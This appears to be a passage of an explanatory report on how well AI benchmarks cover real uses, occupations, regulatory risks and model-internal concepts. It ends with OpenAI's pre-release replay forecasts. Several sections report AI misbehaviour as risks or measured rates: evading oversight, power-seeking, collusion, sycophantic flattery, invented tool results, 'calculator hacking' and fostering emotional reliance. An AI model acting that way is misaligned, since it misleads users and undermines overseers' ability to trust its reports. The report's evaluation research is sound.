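The true figure could be anywhere from 42% to 78%, so a small hospital could not tell from a year's data whether its alert is useful or misses most cases. Small hospitals could pool their results with others that have similar patients. Chang and colleagues found that small hospitals were also less likely than larger ones to report any local evaluation.

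## How much of people's use of AI do benchmarks cover?

Unlike a hospital testing a sepsis alert, a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot doesn't know everything its product is used for, so it can't test every use. Researchers have therefore checked published benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, against lists of things people do. *Coverage* is the share of such a list that at least one test item addresses. The result depends heavily on the list. One study used common requests to chatbots, and another used the occupations of the whole US workforce.

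### Six common uses of a chatbot

*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) starts from a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. The survey's researchers had identified job tasks that ChatGPT could help an average worker finish in half the time at the same quality. Miller and Tang each sorted these tasks by the kind of thinking and output they involved, then discussed their groupings until they agreed on six uses.

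They checked the six uses against Anthropic data that matched more than four million Claude prompts to job tasks. The 100 most frequent tasks accounted for just over half of all prompts, so they reviewed only those. For each use that seemed to fit a task, they wrote an example prompt to check that someone might plausibly ask for it. All 100 tasks fitted at least one of the six uses.

| Use | Example | Share of use in the top 100 tasks | Preferred benchmark |
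|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | Write optimised code | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | Check an email for tone and clarity | 58.9% | None |
| Generation | Write a web page for a bakery | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena (creative writing) |
| Information retrieval | Find the price of mangoes in Australia | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
| Summarisation | Summarise an author's main arguments | 16.6% | MRCR |
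| Data structuring | Convert references to another citation style | 4.0% | None |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several uses.

To find benchmarks that match how people use AI, Miller and Tang listed about 20 that seven developers had reported when releasing models. These covered only technical assistance, information retrieval and summarisation. They then searched more widely and found two suitable tests of writing, but no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work or structuring data.

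They chose among the benchmarks using five criteria. Coherence means that the prompts resemble what a person would type, which rules out multiple-choice questions. Accuracy requires a trustworthy standard for a correct answer. Clarity is about whether the benchmark measures how easy a reply is to understand, relevance is about the breadth of its content, and efficiency is about whether it measures the time or effort saved. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, did best for information retrieval because its questions are open and cover many subjects, and expert annotators agreed on 94.4% of the answers. But it doesn't directly measure clarity or efficiency, and few of the other benchmarks measure efficiency either.

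These judgements come from two researchers, and some are debatable. They preferred MRCR for summarisation, although it tests whether a model can retrieve closely related pieces of information planted in a long text. A model could do that well and still be poor at deciding what belongs in a summary. When they compared models on summarisation, they instead used scores from FACTS Grounding, which checks whether a reply is faithful to its source.

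The large gap for reviewing work comes partly from the method. Miller and Tang allowed a job task to count towards several uses but assigned each benchmark only to the use it tests most directly. For example, they count correcting errors in existing software as both technical assistance and reviewing work, but SWE-bench, in which a model repairs bugs in real programs, counts only as technical assistance. If SWE-bench counted as both, the gap would shrink to reviewing things like emails, reports and homework, which is still a lot of use but probably much less than 58.9%. Miller and Tang acknowledge that they saw only public documentation, so developers may have internal tests for these uses.

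### Agent benchmarks and the US labour market

An AI agent works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in 1,016 occupations. The paper arranges the database into two trees. The domain tree divides work into 23 job families, such as legal work or management, then into occupations and specific tasks. The skill tree divides work into 41 activities, such as getting information, under four broad headings.

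A path runs from the top of a tree to one of its categories. Coverage is then:

Coverage = paths touched by at least one benchmark task / all paths in the tree

Together the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain tree and 85.4% of the skill tree. These figures equal 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities, so coverage was apparently calculated at those levels rather than for individual occupations. Skill coverage is higher because the same activity occurs in many jobs. The domain tree also includes physical work, which lowers its coverage because Wang and colleagues found only two suitable benchmarks for such work.

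A large benchmark can cover very little. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, covers far more than two benchmarks that are many times its size:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Domain coverage | Skill coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| SWE-bench (bug repair) | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |

Most benchmark tasks concern computing and mathematics, a job family with 7.6% of US employment. Some other families also do most of their work on computers but have very few benchmark tasks:

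| Job family | Digital share of work | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to describe and a computer can check the answers. In the skill tree, two activities, getting information and working with computers, similarly dominate the benchmarks, although they represent only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Interacting with other people, which matters in most jobs, hardly appears.

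### The mapping by language model

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to match the benchmark tasks to the trees. They gave it each task's instructions and the whole tree, and had it list every relevant path. To save money, they sampled the larger benchmarks, adding five tasks at a time until new ones increased coverage only slightly. GPT-5 therefore classified 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. It found a valid domain for 91.2% of the classified tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%.

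Human annotators mostly agreed with the results, but the paper describes this check in two different ways. The main text reports two annotators and 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. The appendix reports three annotators and 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. These three annotators graded GPT-5's answers instead of classifying the tasks themselves, which tends to raise agreement because people may accept a reasonable answer they would not have chosen. Some tasks also have no single right answer, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which belongs to media by subject and to computing by method.

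An error rate of about 10% matters most for the smallest categories. If one example in 200 belonged under legal work but GPT-5 had put it elsewhere, the correct legal share would be 0.8%, more than double the measured 0.3%. That would still be tiny compared with computing, so the broad finding holds, but the exact ratios are unreliable.

### What one matching item tests

A path counts as covered if even one benchmark task involves it, so coverage overstates how thoroughly the benchmarks test people's work. Suppose a law firm's staff send a model 600 requests a week to review contracts, 300 to draft letters and 100 to search for past cases. The evaluation suite has 50 items on case searches, one on drafting letters and none on reviewing contracts.

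Kinds of use with at least one item: 2 / 3 = 67%

Requests of a kind with at least one item: 400 / 1,000 = 40%

Requests of a kind with 50 items: 100 / 1,000 = 10%

The single drafting item is close to useless as a test. If a fault spoils one letter in ten, one item will miss it 90% of the time, while 50 items would miss it about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

An item can also test an easier part of the job than the part people want to hand over. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reporters. In a survey of more than 1,500 workers in many occupations, the duty reporters most wanted to hand over to AI was checking facts against reference materials. GDPval's task for reporters is to edit a story using a ready-made packet of sources. JobBench's task is to compare water-quality data from several years with federal guidance, work out where pollution exceeded the limits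 and identify the communities at high risk. The coverage formula counts the reporters' job family as covered if a benchmark includes either task.

JobBench has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, all based on duties that workers said they wanted to delegate. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0 on GDPval but only 38.9 on JobBench's main set. The two scores are not directly comparable. The GDPval figure is the percentage of cases in which graders judged the model's work at least as good as an expert's. JobBench groups its requirements into chains and gives credit for a chain only if the model meets every requirement in it. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on JobBench's easier set, which covers the same occupations, so difficulty, rather than the choice of duties, accounts for much of the gap. Still, a high score on one set of tasks from an occupation doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

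Wang and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks are simplified versions of real work. About 27% require only one activity, and outside computing, business and office work, few tasks take an agent more than six steps. Shrivastava and Aoyagui (2025), in *DICE*, similarly object that many medical benchmarks use questions in the style of licensing exams and leave out the ambiguity of real cases.

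### What people ask Claude to do

Records of AI use are a better guide than employment figures to what people rely on AI for, because employment figures count everyone who does a kind of work, whether or not they use AI for it. If few managers use agents, the shortage of management tasks in benchmarks leaves little relied-upon behaviour untested, even if much of their work is digital.

Anthropic (2026) analysed Claude conversations from 5 to 12 February for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its models. According to The Decoder, the sample contained one million conversations, and coding was the most common use, at 35%. The benchmarks' emphasis on programming therefore looks much more reasonable relative to Claude use than to US employment, where computing and mathematics account for 7.6% of jobs. The remaining benchmark tasks would still have to cover about two thirds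 of use.

Use of the Claude chat service is also becoming more varied. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of its traffic in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. A suite that tested only November's top ten tasks would therefore have covered at most 19% of traffic in February, even if neither the suite nor the model had changed.

Usage records have biases of their own. Claude may attract more programmers than other chatbots do. Counting prompts also gives more weight to people who send many of them. Miller and Tang cite a survey in which 88% of employees who used AI at work had non-technical jobs, although nearly two thirds of the frequent prompts in Anthropic's data concerned technical assistance. They suspect that programmers simply send more prompts. Suppose that 12 programmers send 30 prompts a day each and 88 other employees send two each:

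12 × 30 = 360 prompts from programmers

88 × 2 = 176 prompts from everyone else

Programmers are 12% of these users but send 67% of the prompts. Whether a benchmark designer concentrates on programming or on other uses will therefore depend on whether they give equal weight to each prompt or to each user.

A list of occupations also leaves out private life. In the study of personal guidance described earlier, Anthropic found that about 6% of conversations were requests for advice about the user's own life. Claude was especially prone to flattery when people asked for relationship advice, which is not a task in any job family.

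Even a complete record of requests would not show how much people rely on the results. One user rewrites a drafted letter completely and another sends it unread, but both requests look the same. People also tend to stop asking for things that a model does badly, so the records are poor evidence of what they would like to hand over. JobBench's survey of workers' wishes partly fills that gap. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced and a survey of how people think AI is changing their work.

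### The case for testing a narrow sample

Developers could reply that they don't need a test for every use, because abilities generalise. A model that writes good programs and answers hard science questions can probably reformat a list of references. If so, a modest number of tasks can predict performance on other tasks, and low coverage does little harm.

Benchmark scores give this argument considerable support. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 15 benchmarks rank the same models. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and averages about 0 when the orders are unrelated:

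ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / [*n* × (*n*² − 1)]

*n* is the number of models, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in maths and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in coding. Four of them differ by one place, so the sum of the squared differences is 4:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between scores on different benchmarks. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests given to 591 models.

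Missing scores are also fairly predictable. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) gathered 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which is 23.3% of all possible combinations. Its method predicted held-out scores with a median error of 4.6 points. A customer who needs a model for work that no benchmark covers could therefore sensibly start with one that scores well on many benchmarks. These results also make low coverage alone weaker evidence of a problem, because having few test items for a job family is a problem only if models do worse there than their other scores suggest.

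### Where the prediction fails

The correlations are high partly because they compare old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that some benchmarks include models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Customers usually choose among recent models, whose rankings may vary more from one benchmark to another. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

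Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single general component accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores among models. A much smaller component, which is only borderline significant, separates models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced maths from those with the opposite profile. Several Claude models are at the agent end of this scale, which fits Anthropic's known emphasis on programming agents, and several OpenAI models are at the other end.

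The general component could have two causes. Models may have one underlying ability that improves performance on everything, or they may have many separate abilities that developers improve together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but if the abilities are separate, a use that no developer trains for or measures could lag far behind while every published score rises. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for separate abilities. More correlations between existing benchmarks won't settle the question, because every benchmark covers something that somebody thought to test. Epoch AI suggests trying an unusual test that models have not seen in training, but outsiders rarely know what the training included.

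Work tasks may need their own tests. *One Capability or Many?* describes EconEvals, a set of benchmarks for individual occupations. In most comparisons, EconEvals predicted models' GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did, though the sample was only ten models. In a larger sample of 421 model configurations, the paper's two tests of whether economic benchmarks measure something distinct gave conflicting results.

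Models can also rank in the same order across fields while performing much better in some fields than in others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate. In some fields this was only seconds to minutes in July 2025, although METR thought it might grow exponentially there too. Rankings can differ between fields as well. In JobBench, GPT-5.4 scored higher than the older GPT-5.2 overall (38.9 against 34.3) but lower on management tasks (23.5 against 26.7). The main set has only 65 tasks across all occupations, so the reversal may be due to chance. A company that uses GPT-5.2 for management work would still want to run its own test before upgrading.

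Predicted scores are too imprecise to reveal most of the regressions described in earlier sections. Their median error is 4.6 points. The length limits in Claude Code, for example, caused a 3% drop in one evaluation. A developer who predicted that evaluation's result from other scores, instead of running it, could not have distinguished the drop from ordinary prediction error.

The argument from generalisation is also about ability, but many of the faults described in earlier sections were not losses of ability. GPT-4 solved more programming problems in June 2023 than in March, but far fewer of its replies ran without editing. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in maths and coding tests but flattered its users. High scores on other benchmarks can be good evidence that a model can draft a contract, but they are weak evidence that the next version will keep the same format or will tell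 a client that the contract is a bad idea.

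## Which risks and behaviours do benchmark suites leave out?

Surveys of jobs and everyday requests list what people want AI systems to do. People also rely on these systems not to do certain things, such as helping someone build a chemical weapon or hiding their own actions from the staff who supervise them, and no list of occupations includes those. Researchers have looked for such omissions using three other kinds of list, drawn from European regulation, the inside of a language model, and users' own descriptions of what they need.

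### The EU's list of capabilities and tendencies

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those so capable that their harms could spread across the Union. Article 55, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes, requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, but the Act does not specify which tests to use. The required methods include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm.

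A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Developers are free to ignore the Code, but following it creates a presumption that they comply with the Act (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). A developer who follows it must always assess four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. The Code also lists 13 capabilities that are relevant to such risks, such as autonomy, and nine tendencies, such as discriminatory bias.

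Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, counted how many benchmark questions address each of these 22 entries. They chose five benchmarks that large developers had reported in public documents: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBQ (social stereotypes), CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Big Bench Hard (tasks that earlier models found difficult). They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard expert questions, for a total of 194,955 questions. Experts labelled 597 of them by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched the experts' labels better than two other models did, then labelled the whole collection. A question could get several labels.

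| Entry in the Code | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Knowledge of weapons of mass destruction | 17 | 0.004% |
| Power-seeking and similar behaviour | 15 | 0.1% |
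| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

The last column gives each benchmark equal weight, because MMLU alone supplies 59% of the questions. For hallucination, the six benchmarks' own percentages average out as follows:

(35.8 + 6.9 + 83.0 + 74.1 + 76.6 + 93.4) / 6 = 61.6%

Three of the 13 capabilities and two of the nine tendencies have no questions. The two tendencies are colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them.

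### How far to trust the counts

Some of the large counts overstate how well the benchmarks cover a risk. MMLU supplies more than 88,000 of the questions on hallucination, but they count only because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. TruthfulQA, whose questions were written to draw out falsehoods, supplies only 738. Neither benchmark would show whether an AI medical scribe adds a made-up allergy to a note. The study also counts 9,502 questions on handling images, sound and other media, but most of these only describe something visual in words.

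Gemini's labels agreed well with the experts' overall. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each give a label to a random 10% of the questions. They will agree on 82% of all the questions (0.9² + 0.1²), mostly because both left the label off. Gemini's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities, which would correspond to 95.5% agreement in this example, and 0.82 for tendencies.

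These figures are weak evidence about the rarest entries, though. The experts labelled only 0.3% of the questions, so if the whole collection had contained 100 questions about evading oversight, their sample would probably have included none of them. The zeros are believable mainly because exams, commonsense puzzles and tests for stereotypes are unlikely to include such questions.

The labels for Humanity's Last Exam look wrong. Gemini marked 1,852 of the exam's questions as tests of hallucination, 1,852 as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and 1,855 as tests of reliability. Prandi and colleagues conclude that the exam gives harmful use high priority. It seems more likely that Gemini attached the same three labels to about three quarters of the questions.

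Prandi and colleagues also add up the counts for each of the four risks. Harmful manipulation appears to have 88.2% coverage, but almost all of that comes from questions on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception. Loss of control has 844 questions, but 813 of them carry the label for conflict with human values, which leaves 31 others. Prandi and colleagues found that most of the 813 test knowledge of ethical theories.

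### Do developers test these risks elsewhere?

These are general benchmarks, and developers may test dangerous capabilities separately. The study's survey of developers found that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported using tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but the researchers did not include those tests in their collection. They did include Humanity's Last Exam, which none of the five developers had reported. The count of 17 questions on weapons therefore reflects the researchers' choice of benchmarks more than what developers test.

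Public tests exist for all four risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts 1,188 items from 19 safety benchmarks under these risks and runs them on 18 models. It tests each item in its original form, in a changed form with the same intent, and in a scenario where the model acts as an agent. The agent scenarios matter most for the empty entries, because an exam question can show what a model writes about evading oversight but not whether it would evade oversight while carrying out a task.

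Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also commission confidential evaluations, for example from METR and Apollo, but reply that outsiders cannot hold a company to account for tests that are not on the public record. The confidential evaluations do refute the claim that nobody tests for these risks, which the paper sometimes comes close to making, but they do not help a regulator or customer who needs to see the evidence.

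A suite that covered everything in the Code could still miss behaviour that people depend on, because the Code's own list has omissions too. Sycophancy has no entry of its own among the 22, although OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because of it in April 2025. Emotional reliance has none either, although OpenAI's recent system cards report tests for it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the four named risks hardly mention fundamental rights.

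### A list of concepts from inside a model

Regulators can only list behaviours that somebody has thought of. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction by taking its list from a model's internal activity.

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers. These are hard to interpret because one number usually helps to represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that translates the list into a far longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. It learns to do this so that the few remaining entries are enough to reconstruct the original numbers. Ideally, each entry stands for a single concept, such as football or legal argument. Another language model labels each entry based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

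The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with an autoencoder of about 65,000 concepts. The researchers fed benchmark items to the model and recorded how strongly each concept responded. An item's activation is the average over its tokens, so long items don't count for more than short ones. The coverage score is then:

Coverage score = total activation of the concept in the benchmark / average total activation of all concepts in the benchmark

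A score of 1 means that the concept is as active as the average one. The score for a whole suite is the mean over its benchmarks. Here is an invented example with two benchmarks and three concepts:

| Concept | Activation in A | Score in A | Activation in B | Score in B | Suite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 24 | 2.4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| Legal rules | 6 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Refusing a request | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

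The average activation is 10 in benchmark A and 2 in benchmark B. Refusal is absent from A but gets a low score for the suite because B covers it slightly. If B also had no activation for refusal, the suite score would be zero and the method would classify refusal as missing.

The scores are relative, so none of benchmark A's scores would change if it had ten times as many questions in the same proportions. They show how a suite's questions are distributed across concepts, but not whether the suite has enough questions to test any of those concepts.

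### What ten benchmarks missed

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and bias. They found 314 missing concepts, under 1% of the list, so the suite covers more than 99% of the concepts if one test item is enough to cover a concept, as in the studies of occupations.

Coverage is very uneven, however. One of the ten best-covered concepts was English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams. Many of the worst-covered concepts concerned the assistant itself, including its instructions, how it discusses the user's messages and how it keeps professional boundaries in role-play. The missing concepts included explaining why it needs more information, explaining its limitations, and some legal concepts such as regulatory compliance.

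Chatbot users depend on these behaviours. For example, a person who asks for legal advice relies on the assistant to ask which country they live in, but a maths test gives the assistant no reason to ask anything. The result still partly reflects the choice of benchmarks, since none of the ten was designed to test a chatbot's conduct.

The method may also exaggerate this gap. For these benchmarks, the researchers analysed the test items but not the model's replies, where a concept such as "explaining its limitations" would mostly appear. They did include replies when they applied the method to Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers, and rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the worst-covered concepts. The gap is therefore probably not just a side effect of leaving out the replies.

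Some of the findings are easy to check. The scores suggested that MMLU barely covered the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a keyword search and manual review confirmed that it has no questions on either. Compilation and computer security scored low in SWE-bench, and none of the 12 software projects it draws on is a compiler or a security tool. Benchmark designers could use such results to decide what to add.

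### Activation is not a test

A concept can be active even when the benchmark does not score the corresponding behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B handles only text, but a concept about adjusting image contrast was active on some test items because they contained editing scripts and similar material, so a high coverage score for image editing would not mean that anyone had tested image editing.

The same problem affects the paper's results on model weaknesses. To score a model on a concept, Bohacek and colleagues average its results over all items, giving more weight to those that activate the concept strongly. Llama scored badly on the concept of politely rejecting inappropriate requests, which they connect with sycophancy. But the low score means that Llama did badly on items that activated this concept, whatever those items were testing. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that these items may simply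 have been hard questions.

One attempt to test a suspected weakness directly did not produce enough evidence to confirm it. The scores suggested that Qwen3-4B, another small model, had trouble with foreign names. The researchers gave it a logic problem about two unnamed people ten times, and it answered correctly eight times. When they named the people Omar and Mahmoud, it answered correctly three times out of ten. If the names made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The experiment also had no version with English names, so it can't show whether any effect came from foreign names or from names in general.

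The labels are another weak point because a language model wrote them and they can be too broad. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the method listed "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry" as missing from the suite, although two of the ten benchmarks are made up of mathematics problems. The entry presumably responds to something narrower than its label describes. Anyone using the list needs to read the underlying passages before concluding that a subject is missing.

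Most of the concepts missing from a benchmark are irrelevant to what it tests. Nine of the ten benchmarks each lacked at least 30% of the concepts. But the share of Llama's concepts that Gemini classified as relevant to a benchmark ranged from 4.9% for WinoGrande, which tests pronouns, to 34.5% for Vectara, which tests whether summaries are faithful to their source.

Finally, the method can find only concepts that the model represents. The five models in the study have between two and eight billion weights, so their lists may lack concepts that a larger model would represent. Results from Llama's and Gemma's autoencoders agreed on broad themes but did not match concept by concept. Developers of large models could apply the method to their own systems, whose internal activity outsiders cannot access.

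### Searching benchmarks in plain words

A company choosing a model usually has a more specific question, such as whether any benchmark tests its intended task. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search tool for this purpose. The user describes a use in ordinary language, and the tool searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites for matches.

A plain description of a use makes a poor search query because benchmark items rarely name the skill they test, so a language model writes three sample test questions for that use. The tool converts these questions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and retrieves the benchmark items with the most similar lists. A language model then removes items that are clearly off-topic. The whole search takes about five seconds.

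To check the results, ten language-technology practitioners made 4,260 judgements covering 71 uses. Three people rated each of the top 20 items for every use as relevant (1), partially relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0).

| Type of use | Mean rating by people | Mean rating by AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects, such as law | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| General skills, such as creative writing | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Specific applications, such as winter gardening tips | 0.74 | 0.75 |
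| New uses suggested by practitioners | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Uses with a dedicated existing test | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The first three rows make the tool look better than it is, because Diddee and colleagues had people check only the ten uses of each type on which the AI judge had scored it highest. The figure of 0.70 for new uses is a better guide to what a user can expect. In the last row, the AI judge gave far higher marks than the people did, partly because the researchers had reduced some obscure tests to short descriptions that the raters understood differently.

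The raters often disagreed, and a version of kappa for more than two raters was low, ranging from 0.10 to 0.29. For subjects, this is less worrying than it seems, because when nearly every item gets the same rating, chance agreement is high and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Most disagreements were between "relevant" and "partially relevant". For example, one rater thought a question on classifying emotions was relevant to detecting emotional support in conversations, and another did not. Both views are reasonable, so a single figure can't show whether benchmarks cover that use.

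### Narrow tests of a broad skill

Content validity is how fully a test covers the ability it is meant to measure. A driving test held entirely in car parks would have low content validity, even if the examiner marked it accurately.

Diddee and colleagues examined this by changing one detail of a request at a time. They took 20 broad skills, with about six variants each, and recorded the share of retrieved items that the AI judge rated fully relevant.

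| Skill | Best-covered variant | Worst-covered variant |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a function | Python, 87% | Go, 10% |
| Debugging | Syntax errors, 87% | Memory leaks, 27% |
| Summarising | Legal memo, 100% | Academic abstract, 44% |
| Designing a workout | Rehabilitation, 50% | Flexibility, 11% |

A company that writes its software in Go could therefore choose a model by its "coding" score even though few of the test items resemble the company's work. The score might still be a good guide if skill in Python carries over to Go. It is a less reliable guide to finding memory leaks, because a model can be excellent at correcting syntax and still fail to notice that a program never releases memory.

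These percentages describe the search results, not how many matching items the benchmarks contain. If the tool retrieves 30 items, a variant with 30 good matches and one with 3,000 can both score 100%, so the true differences may be larger. A language model also chose the variants and judged relevance, although a simple keyword search found a similar pattern. The tool searches only the benchmarks in its index, so a low figure for Go doesn't mean no Go benchmark exists.

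### Tests of the same skill that disagree

If two tests measure the same skill, they should put models in roughly the same order. This property is called convergent validity. Diddee and colleagues took uses that already had a dedicated test, retrieved items for the same use from other benchmarks, and compared how the two sets ranked eight open models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

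*C* is the number of pairs of models that both tests rank in the same order, and *D* is the number they rank in opposite orders. Eight models form 28 pairs. If the tests agree on 21 and disagree on seven, tau is (21 − 7)/28, or 0.5. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Small sets of items give unstable rankings even when they measure the right thing. The researchers therefore also drew random samples from the dedicated test, each about as large as the retrieved set, and compared the rankings from these samples with the ranking from the full test. If the samples reach a tau of 0.9 and the retrieved items only 0.2, sample size cannot explain most of the difference.

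Model rankings agreed well for some uses but diverged sharply or even reversed for others. On questions about Hinduism, models that ranked near the top on a multiple-choice knowledge test ranked near the bottom on items from HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. For puzzles, a dedicated test might ask the model to count coloured objects on a desk, while a retrieved item came from someone who wanted help with their first crossword. Some retrieved items were also scored differently, such as by preference between answers instead of against a single correct answer.

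Part of this disagreement may come from the search tool. Choosing the ending of a passage about how to learn about ancient Hinduism requires little knowledge of the religion, so HellaSwag may measure a different skill. The researchers excluded uses whose retrieved items had a mean human rating below 0.5, but a set in which every item is only partially relevant would pass that filter. The results therefore support the claim that tests on the same subject can measure different skills more strongly than the claim that two good tests of one skill disagree.

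That is still a practical problem for anyone who chooses a test by its name or subject. The eight models here had between 4 and 14 billion weights, so they were closer to a customer's likely shortlist than the mix of old and new models behind Epoch AI's high correlations. A customer who gets two conflicting rankings can use BenchBrowser to read the items behind them and trust the set that looks more like the intended work. But the search starts from the customer's own description, so it won't reveal that the tests omit a behaviour the customer relies on without having thought about it.

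## Testing on real traffic and monitoring after release

Before releasing a new model, a developer can replay past user conversations on it and grade its replies. These conversations include requests that nobody would have thought to describe to a search tool like BenchBrowser. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and has published forecasts made this way alongside the rates it later observed.

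### How a replay works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tests a new model on real conversations. OpenAI picks a random user message from recent conversations and deletes everything that came after it in that conversation. The new model writes the next reply. Graders, which are language models with written instructions, check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for kinds not yet on the list. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on the model's real replies and compares the rates of misbehaviour with those from the test.

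If the graders flag 20 of 100,000 replayed replies for harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 replies in actual use. Most test suites can't predict this rate because their prompts are deliberately difficult. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.2 system card that its Production Benchmarks have the same limitation, although they come from real conversations.

OpenAI's researchers published an earlier version of the method, called "production evaluations", in December 2025. The later study uses a slightly revised version of its list of misaligned behaviours. It covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, Codex and the API, and for technical reasons they also left out conversations with attached files. The forecasts are therefore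 weak evidence of how the models behave for companies whose software reads replies from the API, or for people who upload a contract for review.

### Predicted and observed rates

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The forecasts come from replaying conversations that users had with GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
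|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

False claims about tools tripled, almost exactly as the replay predicted. The replay also predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, which OpenAI had added to its standard tests after problems in 2025, but the rate rose to two and a half times its previous level.

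Williams and colleagues measure forecast error by dividing the larger of the forecast and true rates by the smaller. For emotional reliance, the error is 32.1 / 10.6, or about 3. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the true rate is 10, an error of 1.5 means a forecast of either 15 or 6.7.

Replay was good at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. Across three releases, the rate of a given kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with seven for the deliberately difficult prompts.

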